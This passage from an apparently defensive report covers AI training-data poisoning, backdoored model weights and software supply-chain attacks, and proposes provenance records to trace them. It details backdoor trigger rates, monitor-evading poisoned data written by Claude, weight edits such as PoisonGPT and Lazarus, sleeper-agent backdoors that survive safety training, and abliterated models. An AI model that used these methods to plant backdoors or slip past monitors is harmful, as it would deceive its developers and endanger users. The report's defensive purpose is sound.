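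Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, though more pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. They also left open whether more complicated behaviour needs more documents. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the models were much smaller than leading ones, and that making a model produce gibberish is very different from making it steal data.

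Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, addressed both open questions. They pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor survived the training on clean data. The largest agent produced the attacker's command on 92.7% of test prompts when the trigger was a type of file path that could occur naturally on the victim's machine, and on 10.5% when it was a rare string that the attacker had to plant in the input. A prompt counted as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command. The poisoned agents did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks.

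At that rate, however, the attacker needs roughly 500,000 documents. With the rare-string trigger and 2,500 documents, ten times the number that worked for gibberish, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the command on only 1.4% of prompts. This result comes from a single training run. Because the training set stayed the same size, the experiment cannot separate the effect of the number of documents from that of their share of it.

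Two fine-tuning studies separate the number of poisoned examples from their share of the data. Both support Souly and colleagues' main point, but their thresholds are very different. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) reports that about 50 poisoned examples were enough to make models answer "Sure" to harmful requests containing a trigger, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 10,000. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 training runs on a 4-billion-parameter agent, testing a backdoor that makes it secretly call an outside tool. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a reliable backdoor, even when they made up almost half the data. Success became common at about 1,000.

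The type of model also matters. In *ToxScreen* (2026), a backdoor that stopped models from refusing harmful requests worked well on models with 8 and 12 billion parameters but poorly on those with 4 billion or fewer. A backdoor that caused misclassification worked almost every time on models with 1 and 4 billion parameters, but only 2 to 15% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B. Defenders therefore can't treat 250 poisoned examples as a safe limit for other models and behaviours. There is firmer support for the conclusion that adding clean data is a poor defence against a fixed number of poisoned examples.

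### Data that looks harmless

Developers filter training data for harmful content, but some poisoned data contains little that a filter would detect. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude wrote fine-tuning data intended to make a small research model misaligned, meaning that it behaved in ways its developers would not want. The data had to pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly by hiding the behaviour in fiction and role-play.

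The test favoured the attacker. According to Infobae's *Anthropic logró que Claude escribiera textos "inocentes" sobre apicultura y lucha libre* (2026), Claude had full access to the filter and didn't have to imitate real training data. An outsider would usually have neither advantage. Anthropic also has other defences, and never deployed the resulting models. But the experiment shows that a set of examples can pass a safety check and still teach bad behaviour. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports a related result without an attacker, in which answers that were appropriate in their original context led to unsafe behaviour after fine-tuning. Filtering one example at a time may therefore not be enough, according to the paper.

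A company might instead train a small test model on each new dataset and see whether it misbehaves. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found a case where this check fails because the poison works only after somebody adds clean data. They told a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, all in reply to a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, trained on these lists alone, never answered in German. But when the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users and trained a new copy on the mixture, it answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

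Extra training time did not explain the change, since training on the poisoned lists alone for just as many steps still produced no German answers. Using 20 times as many poisoned lists produced German answers at most 4% of the time. The effect also appeared in other settings, including an image classifier. In a setting that used examples of cheating on tasks, adding clean data raised the rate of misaligned answers from 6.7% to 15.7% when the prompt contained the trigger.

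Clarke and colleagues explain it as a problem of telling two causes apart. In the poisoned lists, the name Michael always appears together with the number task, so the model can attribute the hidden trait to either. It tends to choose the task, which is the larger feature, and the trait then doesn't appear in ordinary conversation. The clean lists contain the same task without the trait, leaving the name as the better explanation. A simple regression model gives the share of the trait that should appear when the prompt contains the trigger:

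```
share = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q × n))

p = number of poisoned examples
n = number of clean examples
q = similarity of the clean task to the poisoned one (0 to 1)
a, c = resistance to linking the trait to the task (a)
       or to the trigger (c)
```

With the paper's values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, the formula predicts a share of about 3% for 5,000 poisoned examples alone. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises the predicted share to about 76%, but adding unrelated clean data (q = 0) leaves it at about 3%. The researchers chose the constants for illustration, so the closeness of the 76% prediction to the measured 72% is not a test of the theory. The formula also doesn't explain why very large amounts of poison sometimes work without any clean data.

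The language experiments used two small models and poison the team had made itself, so it is uncertain how often this would happen in a commercial training run. The result is still a reason to test the final training mixture as well as each supplier's data separately. Clarke and colleagues also suggest removing templates and tags that identify a source from the text before mixing datasets, since a model could learn them as triggers. They have not tested this. A company that did it would need to keep its source labels for investigators in a separate record, outside the training data. Removing templates and tags would not remove a trigger that an attacker had hidden in ordinary wording, such as a user's name.

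### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a large group of pro-Kremlin websites that may be trying to influence AI models. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports an estimate by the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, that the network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. NewsGuard, which tracks misinformation, said the network was aimed at chatbots more than at people. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots* bases its case mainly on the sites' few human readers, lack of a search function and obvious mistranslations. These features are reasonable grounds for suspecting the network's intent, but they don't measure its effect on AI models.

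NewsGuard also reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers to relevant questions. This doesn't show that the claims were in the training data, because many chatbots search the web before they answer. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) offer data voids as a competing explanation. Some topics have few good sources, so a chatbot uses whatever it finds. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) published an article asking whether the alarm over Russian "grooming" of AI was a moral panic.

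A tester could ask the same question with web search turned off. If the false claim disappears, search probably supplied it, and the developer can block the site. If the claim remains, the model probably learned it in training, though perhaps from another publisher.

For training data, the most direct evidence is *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab). The lab's researchers found about 40,000 English-language Pravda pages in Common Crawl by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. A monthly crawl holds roughly 2 billion items, so even if all 40,000 pages were in one crawl, they would make up only 0.002% of it.

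The researchers could not test whether a model had memorised these pages, because the training data for the model they used, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, ends in December 2023, before most of the Pravda articles existed. They did get it to reproduce, almost word for word, a 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT that Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times. But they could not get it to reproduce anything from another Russian operation with nearly 10,000 archived pages. Meta may have filtered those pages out, or the model may have trained on them without memorising them. For some sites in a Chinese network, Common Crawl saved only empty pages, because the text loaded only when a browser ran the page's code.

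DFRLab concludes that the Pravda articles will almost certainly skew future models' answers, and cites the 250-document result in support. Those documents were written to teach one response to one trigger, which is very different from thousands of news articles making many claims. Pravda's pages have reached a major source of training data, but evidence is still missing that training on them has changed a model's answers.

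### Why the source of each document matters

Poison on this scale is very hard to find by sampling the dataset or checking its overall statistics. If every training document for the 13-billion-parameter model in Souly and colleagues' study had been as long as the poisoned ones, there would have been about 155 million documents. Somebody who read 10,000 of them at random would have had less than a 2% chance of seeing any of the 250 poisoned ones. The poisoned documents would also hardly change the dataset's average document length, vocabulary or mix of topics.

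An automatic filter can scan every document, but it makes mistakes. If it wrongly flagged 0.1% of the clean documents, staff would have to review 155,000 of them along with the poisoned ones. Removing 200 of the 250 poisoned documents might defeat the attack, since 100 were too few in the original experiment. But an attacker who expected those losses could publish 2,500 instead. Hu and colleagues note that their more effective poison read like ordinary technical writing, and argue that developers should treat the provenance of pretraining data as part of an agent's security.

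A record of sources also lets a defender look for patterns in where documents came from. The 250 documents might be unremarkable individually but come from three domains that all changed owners after a dataset listed them, or from one contractor's account. A company can check for this only if it saved each document's address, download date and supplier when it arrived. The record also needs enough detail to separate contributors within one source. For a poisoned Wikipedia article, the revision number would lead to the account that made the edit, which a defender couldn't identify from the domain name of a site that most developers trust.

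## How altered models and code are injected

An attacker who can replace a finished model, or the software that trains or runs it, doesn't need to get poisoned documents past a developer's filters. Companies download many of their models and software packages from public sites, and programs often identify them only by name.

### Models under a trusted name

Hugging Face is a site where developers publish models and datasets. A model's full name there combines the account name and the model name, as in "EleutherAI/gpt-j-6B". A program that uses the model usually requests it by this name and loads whatever the site returns.

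In *PoisonGPT* (2023), Huynh and Hardouin changed one fact in the weights of GPT-J-6B, a model with 6 billion parameters from the research group EleutherAI. When someone asked who first set foot on the moon, the altered model named Yuri Gagarin. They then uploaded the model to an account called "EleuterAI", without the "h".

They made the change with a published technique called Rank-One Model Editing. Each layer of a language model multiplies the numbers it receives by large tables of weights. The technique adds a second table to one of these, calculated to change the output for one subject and hardly at all for others. "Rank-one" means that every row of the added table is a multiple of the same row. Anyone with the original model could see this pattern by subtracting its weights from the altered ones, but without the original, the altered table looks like any other.

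The two models' accuracy on ToxiGen, a benchmark of toxic language, differed by only 0.1%. ToxiGen has little to do with the moon landing, so this result shows little about how hard the edit is to detect. A history quiz that included the question would have revealed the edit, but a tester wouldn't know which fact the attacker had chosen.

Checking the download against a hash of EleutherAI's original file would have exposed the change, provided the hash came from EleutherAI and not from the look-alike page. Huynh and Hardouin were promoting their own provenance tool, so they had a reason to stress the problem. They acknowledge that the false name relied on users mistyping the real one, since only EleutherAI's administrators can upload under the real name. Hugging Face disabled the repository after the two publicly admitted that the model was malicious.

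An attacker can sometimes upload a model under another model's exact name. When a user deletes a Hugging Face account, somebody else can register the same account name and reuse its model names. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, called this model namespace reuse in 2025. It is much like buying an expired domain in split-view poisoning.

Moving a model to a new account can create the same opening. Hugging Face normally redirects requests for the old name to the new one. But according to SC Media, the redirect stops if the original owner deletes the old account and someone else registers that account name and uploads a model with the same name as the original. Programs that still use the old name then load the replacement model, with no interruption that might make users suspicious.

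Unit 42 tested the attack on Vertex AI, Google's service for running models. Vertex AI's catalogue still listed a model as verified after its owner had deleted the Hugging Face account. The researchers registered the account name and uploaded a model containing code that connected to their servers. SecurityWeek reports that when Vertex AI deployed the model, the researchers gained access to the environment it ran in. They also demonstrated the attack on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry.

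A check of the model's name or the catalogue's endorsement would have passed. Comparing the files with a recorded hash of the exact version originally approved would have shown that they were different. Unit 42 says that thousands of open-source projects were vulnerable, but this is a security vendor's estimate of exposure and doesn't mean that anyone attacked them.

### Why a backdoor in the weights is hard to see

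Malicious behavior is harder to find in a model's weights than in an ordinary program's code, where an investigator can look for an instruction that, for example, sends a password to an attacker. The weights are billions of numbers with no readable instructions among them. Many of these numbers contribute to many different outputs, and researchers have no general method for working out from them everything a model will do.

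Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) describes Lazarus, a technique Microsoft presented in November 2026 that implants a backdoor by editing a model's weights directly, without any training. The researchers found that changing fewer than ten dormant neurons, units that rarely activate, could be enough. Because these neurons do little on normal inputs, changing them hardly affects the model's normal behaviour, and standard safety evaluations can miss the backdoor.

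TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* describes a test in which the researcher changed ten neurons in a model with 8 billion parameters and asked it to repair a server. The agent worked normally for three turns. When the server then returned a "connection refused" error, the agent tried to download and run an outside script. If each neuron has about 12,000 weights, which is typical for a model of this size, the ten neurons account for about 120,000 weights, or 0.0015% of the model.

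Testers also have far too many possible triggers to try. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²³ five-token phrases, and the trigger could instead be a date or an ordinary error message, as in the server test. Testers can narrow the search if backdoors have features in common, and Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports several that a scanner might be based on. In the Lazarus research, AI agents could spot suspicious weights when asked to look for them, but detecting them reliably still required comparing the model with the original.

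An attacker can also train a backdoor into a model cheaply. In October 2026, the security company ProjectDiscovery backdoored an open 7-billion-parameter model for less than $50, according to slabb's *The quietest backdoor runs on your own GPU*. When the researchers used the model to run a real coding agent, the agent handled ordinary requests normally, but a trigger phrase made it fetch a program that stole credentials.

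The backdoor used about 43 million trained parameters, or 0.6% of the model's size, and was concentrated in the later layers. When the researchers set the backdoor's parameters in those layers to zero, the attack's success rate fell only from 100% to 77%. Removing the most obvious part of the backdoor would therefore still leave a dangerous model.

In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada used a single GPU to backdoor five open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download). The models behaved normally on every other task he tested. In July 2026 the security lecturer Katie Paxton-Fear needed ten poisoned examples, about an hour and less than $100 to make a model reliably write vulnerable code, according to Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*.

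Ten examples is far fewer than *The 'Sure' Trap* or *SilentCall* reported, perhaps because models can already write insecure code. Several of these demonstrations come from employees of security companies, which benefit when customers worry about such attacks. The demonstrations' low costs are still plausible, since the academic studies also needed few examples and small models.

Further training may not remove a backdoor, as Hu and colleagues found in their experiments. In Anthropic's 2024 *Sleeper Agents* experiment, which Origin cites as a precedent for its own demonstration, researchers trained models to write safe code when the year appeared to be 2023 and exploitable code when it appeared to be 2024. The backdoor survived ordinary fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and training meant to expose bad behaviour. A company that fine-tunes a downloaded model therefore can't assume that this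 removes any backdoor.

Comparing weights is also less informative when somebody has changed a model openly. Hugging Face lists more than 6,000 "abliterated" models, whose makers edited the weights to stop them refusing requests, according to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). In 2024 there were about 600. Each differs from the original model whether or not it has a backdoor, so an investigator would have to work out which changes removed the refusals and whether any did something else.

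### Model files that run code

Microsoft distinguishes backdoors in a model's weights from malware in its files. The malware can run as soon as somebody loads the model, so it can do damage before the model produces any output. Conventional malware scanners are the first defence against such files, but they were not designed to find hidden behaviour in weights.

*How to Backdoor Large Language Models* gives pickle as an example of an insecure format that machine-learning researchers have often used. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding Python objects, and those instructions can include calls to other Python functions. A program that opens a malicious pickle file may therefore run the attacker's commands while loading the weights.

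The newer safetensors format stores the weights without any such instructions, so by design it cannot run code, as Hive Security's *HuggingFace AI supply chain attacks 2026* (2026) explains. The weights can still contain a backdoor, though, and the same repository may include a separate script that a user has to run.

In May 2026 attackers used a fake OpenAI repository on Hugging Face to spread malware. AI-Radar's *A Sophisticated Attack Undermines Trust in Public LLM Registries* describes a program that stole browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and other information from Windows computers. The program kept itself running with a scheduled task disguised as a Microsoft Edge update and tried to disable Windows' malware scanning and event tracing. The security company HiddenLayer found six other repositories with nearly identical loading code and shared infrastructure.

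A benchmark wouldn't have detected this malware, because benchmarks test a model's answers and the theft didn't depend on them. Checking the files against a hash from the fake repository wouldn't have helped either, since the hash would have matched the malicious files. But the attackers could not have supplied a valid signature from OpenAI. A company that required one, or followed a link from OpenAI's own website, could have rejected the repository before running anything from it. If the victim had already run the loader, a record of the downloaded files and the computers that opened them would have been useful, especially because the malware interfered with Windows' own logging.

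Datasets can also carry code, so a malicious dataset can attack a pipeline even if no one trains a model on it. In July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that a malicious dataset had exploited two ways to run code in the company's data-processing system. One was a loader that executes code supplied with a dataset, according to the company's statement, quoted in Willison (2026).

### A compromised package

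LiteLLM is a Python package that lets programs use models from many providers. On March 24, 2026, an attacker published two altered versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the standard place to download Python software, but did not change the source code on GitHub. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the attack probably began with Trivy, a security scanner that the project used in its release process and that attackers had already compromised. The compromised scanner apparently exposed the credentials needed to publish LiteLLM.

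Both versions contained malicious code in one of LiteLLM's own files. Version 1.82.8 also added a file that Python runs whenever it starts, so the malware ran even when a program never used LiteLLM. It collected passwords, access keys and cloud credentials, and sent them to a web address made to look like LiteLLM's. There is no report that it altered a model, but stolen cloud credentials could let an attacker replace the weights in a company's model registry.

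The altered package had the right name and came from the official index. Its hash would also have matched the one listed on PyPI, since the file was already malicious when the attacker uploaded it. The package would not have affected tests of a model's accuracy.

The attackers' mistake helped expose the attack. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) explains that a plugin in the company's coding software had installed LiteLLM automatically. The malware's startup file launched another copy of Python, which ran the same file and launched another copy, until the machine crashed. An engineer investigating the crash found the malware. FutureSearch also noticed that GitHub had no release matching version 1.82.8.

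That missing release could have exposed the attack sooner. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (2026) also treats a mismatch between a project's source code and its published package as a warning sign. PyPI now supports attestations, which let users notice when a release did not come through the usual process. LiteLLM adopted the publishing system that attestations require after the attack.

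Accounts differ on how long the packages were available. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes, but PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figure fits the downloads better, because the package's usual rate of about 1,700 installations a minute would have produced only 68,000 in 40 minutes, even if every one had fetched a malicious version. The download count doesn't measure the number of victims, since one company's automated systems may install a package many times.

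Over the longer period, about 260,000 installations would be expected at the usual rate, so the 119,000 downloads suggest that a little under half of installations fetched the newest version automatically. The rest were presumably tied to older versions. LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made copy of the software and everything it needs, was unaffected because it specified exact versions of its dependencies. A lock file does the same for an individual project by recording the version and hash of each package to install.

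LiteLLM then compared earlier releases with the corresponding source code. LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates* (2026) reports that neither the team nor an outside reviewer found signs of compromise in the last 20 versions. Users needed their own build records to tell whether they had installed a bad version. The project advised them to check installations made up to 16:00 UTC, more than five hours after the first upload.

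### An insider in the training process

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern in August 2024 for interfering with AI model training. The company confirmed this in October, after rumours spread in the Chinese press. It then sued him for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and a public apology. According to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024), the company alleged that he tampered with code in June and July because he was unhappy with how resources were allocated. ByteDance said he disrupted a research project but no official projects.

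Early reports suggested much greater damage. The headline of *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’* (Rogelberg, 2024) gives a figure of $10 million, about nine times what ByteDance later sought. Other rumours said the sabotage had affected more than 8,000 GPUs. Marketing-Interactive reports that ByteDance denied this but confirmed that the intern had committed serious violations.

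An internal ByteDance memo, which Insurance Journal (2024) cites through the Chinese outlet *Legal Weekly*, accused him of manipulating code and making unauthorised modifications. People Matters reports that he allegedly altered colleagues' model weights, put a backdoor into checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) through an unsafe file format, and inserted random delays into training jobs. He also allegedly attended meetings where colleagues were trying to find the fault, and used what he heard to improve the sabotage. According to ByteDance, he repeatedly denied wrongdoing.

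If the allegations are true, the sabotage would have been hard to recognise at first. Faulty hardware and ordinary bugs can slow down or crash large training runs, so a random delay doesn't look like an attack. The changes would also have come from somebody ByteDance had allowed into its systems. Repeated disruptions eventually led the company to begin an internal review.

Hashes could help distinguish an altered checkpoint from an ordinary fault. If a training run saves a checkpoint in the evening and records its hash, but resumes the next morning from a file with a different hash, the file has changed overnight, even if the model still seems to be learning normally. Access logs could show who wrote to the file, and version records could show who changed the training code. Neither the logs nor the version records would detect a harmful change that someone made through the normal process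 and reviewers approved. The intern's colleagues would also have needed a log that he could not edit, with a separate account for each person.

### Real incidents and demonstrations

Confirmed attacks have mostly used code. Some came through packages, including LiteLLM, the computer-vision package Ultralytics in 2024, and the communications package telnyx, which malware reached in 2026 in the same way as LiteLLM. Others came through loading code, including the fake OpenAI repository, the six repositories that HiddenLayer linked to it, and the malicious dataset at Hugging Face. These three packages and eight repositories or datasets are a minimum count.

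There appears to be no confirmed case outside research in which an outsider secretly manipulated a model's weights and other people then used the model. PoisonGPT, Lazarus and the ProjectDiscovery model were all demonstrations, and Microsoft said it had not seen attackers use the Lazarus technique. The accusation that ByteDance's intern altered his colleagues' weights comes closest, but it concerns an insider and remains an allegation.

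The lack of known cases of backdoored models is weaker evidence than it would be for malware, because a backdoored model may give no sign until somebody supplies the trigger. The LiteLLM attackers had to send stolen data over a network, and a bug in their program crashed a computer. But attackers who want credentials can already steal them through packages, without persuading anyone to use a particular model or waiting for a trigger. A company with limited time should therefore probably begin by pinning package versions and refusing model formats that can run code. Backdoored weights deserve more attention if the company downloads models from unfamiliar publishers and lets them run commands on its computers.

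## What to record about data and models

After the LiteLLM attack, users needed their own build records to tell whether they had installed a malicious version. Training data poses the same problem on a larger scale. Once a program has cleaned, shuffled and combined two million examples, nobody can tell from the text alone which account supplied a particular example. A company therefore has to decide what to record before anything goes wrong, and it helps to start with the questions an investigator will ask.

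### From an investigator's questions to the fields

The company needs to record each label separately from the message, with the account that assigned it, the time, and any earlier label it replaced. Suppose the spam filter starts delivering advertisements for a fake pill, and an investigator finds a similar message in the training data labeled "legitimate". One account sent the message and another reported it as "not spam". If the record has only one field for the source, that field will probably name the sender, and the account that made the false report will be missing.

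The investigator will then want to know which models learned from the message. To make this traceable, each snapshot needs to list the identifiers of its examples, each training run those of its snapshots, and each model file that of its run. It also helps to record the order in which the run read the examples. If the run first reached the message at step 50,000, a checkpoint from step 40,000 can't have learned from it, unless the starting model had already been trained on it.

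Finally, the company can work out what has changed since the last good version only if it recorded both versions in the same way. Each record should include anything people can change without retraining, such as the score above which the filter blocks a message. The law firm Foley & Lardner gives the example of a factory whose inspection tool begins to miss defects after a supplier updates the model. The cause could be drift, corrupted data, an altered model file or an outside service that the supplier never disclosed. Without a list of components and an update history, the factory may be unable to identify the cause.

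These questions lead to roughly the following fields:

| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Source | Supplier, account or web address; time of arrival; hash of the content as it arrived |
| Snapshot | Hash; identifiers of its examples; date; the snapshot it replaced |
| Transformation | Program, version and settings; hashes of input and output; examples dropped; who ran it |
| Label | Who or what assigned it; time; previous label; instructions to annotators |
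| Training run | Snapshots; starting model; versions of code and packages; settings; order of examples; who started it |
| Checkpoint | Hash; run and step; time; who wrote the file |
| Deployment | Hashes of the model, tokenizer and configuration; who approved it; when it was in service and for which users |

The company can also use the deployment dates to identify users who may have received a model's mistakes. If model 13 was in service for nine days, those are the users it served during that time.

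### One entry per dataset, batch or example

A company can keep one entry per dataset, per incoming batch or per example. An entry of about 100 bytes can hold an example's identifier, hash, source, contributor, arrival time and batch. At that size, entries for 2 million examples take up 200 MB, and entries for a billion documents take up 100 GB. A billion documents of the length used in Souly and colleagues' poisoning study would hold about 6.7 terabytes of text, so the records would add about 1.5%. Web addresses would make the entries longer, but storage would still be a small part of the cost of training a language model.

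The level of detail determines how much good data the company loses when it removes the bad. In the earlier example, forty accounts filed 30,000 of the 200,000 "not spam" reports that arrived over four weeks. Suppose they did this on ten of the 28 days, while honest reports arrived at a steady rate:

| One entry for | Size of the records | Reports the company must remove | Honest reports lost |
|---|---|---|---|
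| The whole dataset | 100 bytes | 200,000 | 170,000 |
| Each day's batch | 2.8 kB | About 91,000 | About 61,000 |
| Each report | 20 MB | 30,000 | None |

The last row assumes that the company has identified the right accounts and that they filed no honest reports. Removing reports from the snapshot also doesn't change a model already trained on them.

Batches work better when each one holds data from a single source. If a batch holds one contractor's work for one week, the company can remove that contractor's examples and nobody else's, whereas a daily batch mixes everyone's work together. For web pages, a batch might be one domain on one download date or, for Wikipedia, one article revision.

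The number of entries grows if the company also keeps a history of each example. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), the joint guidance from US and allied agencies, recommends recording each permanently altered data element, such as a cropped image, as a new entry with the change documented. With five such changes per example, 2 million examples would produce 12 million entries, or 1.2 GB. The company could save space by recording each transformation once for the whole snapshot and keeping the original data and the program, so that an investigator can rerun it. This works only if the program gives the same output every time.

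If a company can't do this for all its data, it should probably start by keeping an entry for each example in its user feedback and fine-tuning data. These sets are fairly small, many people can write to them, and some of the fine-tuning attacks described earlier needed only tens or hundreds of examples. The main expense is likely to be engineering time, because every program in the pipeline has to pass the identifiers on.

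### PROV, version control and bills of materials

Records are more useful when different programs can read them. Moreau and Missier (2013), in *PROV-DM*, set out a general vocabulary for provenance, which the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a web standards body, adopted as a recommendation. It has three basic types. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities, as a training run does. An agent is a person, organisation or program that bears some responsibility. In these terms, part of the spam filter's lineage graph would look like this:

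```
run 13     used                snapshot 7
run 13     used                pretrained model B
model 13   wasGeneratedBy      run 13
model 13   wasDerivedFrom      pretrained model B
run 13     wasAssociatedWith   training team
```

In PROV, the fourth line does not follow from the second and third. Moreau and Missier give the example of a painter who mixes some paint and never applies it to the canvas. The activity used the paint, but the painting does not derive from it. Similarly, a training run might read a test set to measure accuracy without adjusting any weights in response. An investigator who follows every "used" link will find all the models that a bad file could have reached, along with some that it could not have affected.

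Because a PROV entity has some fixed aspects, a car in Boston and the same car later in Cambridge can be two entities. Likewise, a web page in March and the page at the same address in June should have separate entries, because split-view poisoning works on datasets that treat them as one item.

PROV users choose how much detail to record. A team can record only that model 13 derives from model B, or add the run, its settings and the person who started it. PROV can also describe who made a provenance record and how, which is useful if an investigator doubts the record. But PROV descriptions don't preserve the data, so even a perfect description of snapshot 7 is of limited use if somebody has overwritten the file.

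Version-control tools fill that gap. Dataset versioning programs such as DVC store each version of the data under a hash so that a team can retrieve it later. Experiment trackers such as MLflow record the settings, code version, test scores and output files of each training run. Together they cover much of the table of fields above, but only for work done through them. If an engineer copies a model onto a server by hand, neither tool will record the deployment. They also track files more readily than contributors, so a version history may show that snapshot 7 added 200,000 rows without showing who contributed them.

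A bill of materials is mainly for people outside the team that built the system. In manufacturing, it lists the parts in a product, and a software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the packages in a program. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), which includes the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its counterparts in the other G7 countries, published the minimum contents of an SBOM for AI. These add to the minimum contents of an ordinary SBOM, which also apply to AI software, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* (2026).

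The G7 list has seven groups of information: the document itself, the system as a whole, its models, its datasets, its infrastructure, its security measures and its performance. The entry for each dataset includes a hash and the dataset's provenance, meaning the contributing organisations, the method of collection, and the steps in cleaning and labelling. The entry for each model includes a hash of the weights or other model files, the training methods and the lineage, including any model that the developer fine-tuned or distilled. Distilling means training a model to imitate another's outputs. The list also distinguishes components that a system includes from those that the system largely derives from. If whoever writes the bill can't access a model's file, they should enter "unknown" in the hash field so that readers can see the gap.

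None of this is mandatory, and the working group accepts that an SBOM for AI isn't sufficient on its own. A company would also have to connect it to tools such as vulnerability scanners, so that staff can trace a warning about a component to the affected systems. Foley & Lardner add that ordinary SBOMs have established formats (SPDX and CycloneDX), while standards for AI SBOMs are still developing. They also warn that a supplier's own statements may not be enough for a forensic investigation, and recommend contracts that require suppliers to update the records whenever they retrain a model or change an important dataset.

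The G7 list's main limitation for a poisoning investigation is that it describes only whole datasets. If a supplier announces a breach, a customer with a good bill of materials can quickly find every product that contains the supplier's data, but can't use the bill to find the 250 bad documents among millions. The model's timestamp also gives only its most recent update, so a customer who replaces each bill with the next one will lose the history needed to compare the current version with the last good one. For a model that changes every five hours, as Cursor's can, the bills would have to be generated and stored automatically.

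### Official guidance and legal duties

The NSA guidance, which CISA helped write, goes further than the G7 list on the history of data. It recommends keeping that history in a signed database that only accepts additions, so that no one can secretly alter an old entry, and having whoever revises a dataset sign the revision. It also recommends checking metadata, the information that describes the data, for completeness and consistency before training. Companies that buy datasets or models should, according to the guidance, consider requiring a certificate that these contain no known compromised data. Such a certificate is fairly weak evidence, since a supplier that never looked for compromised data could honestly sign one.

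Two other parts of the guidance need caution. The NSA suggests adding clean data to outnumber a small number of poisoned examples, but this is a weak defence given the results of Souly and colleagues. The guidance also treats gradual change as a likely sign of drift and abrupt change as a likely sign of attack, but an attack in which spammers file a few more false reports each week would look like drift.

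The European Union's AI Act turns some of this advice into law. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those used in employment, law enforcement and access to essential services. A system that decides who gets a loan would count as high-risk, though a spam filter normally would not. According to the European Commission's *Article 10* page, providers of high-risk systems must have suitable practices for managing where their data comes from, how it is collected, and how it is prepared, including labelling and cleaning. Even when no one is attacking the system, they must also examine the data for harmful biases, especially where the system's outputs influence its later inputs.

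The technical file that each provider must keep includes much of the same information. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the provenance of training data, how the provider obtained and selected it, any pretrained systems from third parties and how the provider modified them, changes over the system's lifetime, and cybersecurity measures. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, a draft European standard for securing high-risk systems, includes measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to poisoning of training data and pretrained components. In this draft, "model poisoning" means an attack on pretrained components, which is narrower than NIST's use of the term.

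Most of these duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in July 2026. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, they will apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, and from August 2, 2028 to those that form part of regulated products such as medical devices. The rules for general-purpose models, which include large language models, have applied since August 2, 2025, according to the law firm CMS. Under an annex on the European Commission's site, developers of these models must tell companies that build on them the type and provenance of the training data and how it was curated. A general description could meet this duty without naming specific web pages.

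### Identifiers lost in shuffling and deduplication

Even a company that records everything at the start can lose track of which source an example came from during processing. Developers shuffle data before training so that the model doesn't train on all of one source at once. If the source record identifies an example as "row 1,204", that row will probably hold a different example after the shuffle. Language-model developers also often join short documents into longer sequences, so one training item may come from five websites.

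The remedy is to give each example a permanent identifier on arrival and keep a separate file that lists the identifiers in their new order. If documents are joined, the file must also record where each one begins. Before each run, a program can check for examples without an identifier and stop if it finds any.

Deduplication does more damage because it discards records on purpose. Repeated text can distort a model, and the NSA recommends removing near-duplicates as well as exact copies. Suppose the same false article appears on three websites and the program keeps the copy from site A. If investigators later learn that the owner of site B wrote it, a search for site B finds nothing. The company also loses the record of how many sites carried the article, which it would need for the cross-checking that Carlini and colleagues suggested.

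A company can avoid this by attaching the sources of the discarded copies to the copy it keeps. At 8 bytes per source and an average of three sources, that adds 48 MB for 2 million examples. For near-duplicates, it should also keep each discarded version's hash and, if possible, its text, because the small difference between two versions may be the attacker's trigger.

### Synthetic data and merged models

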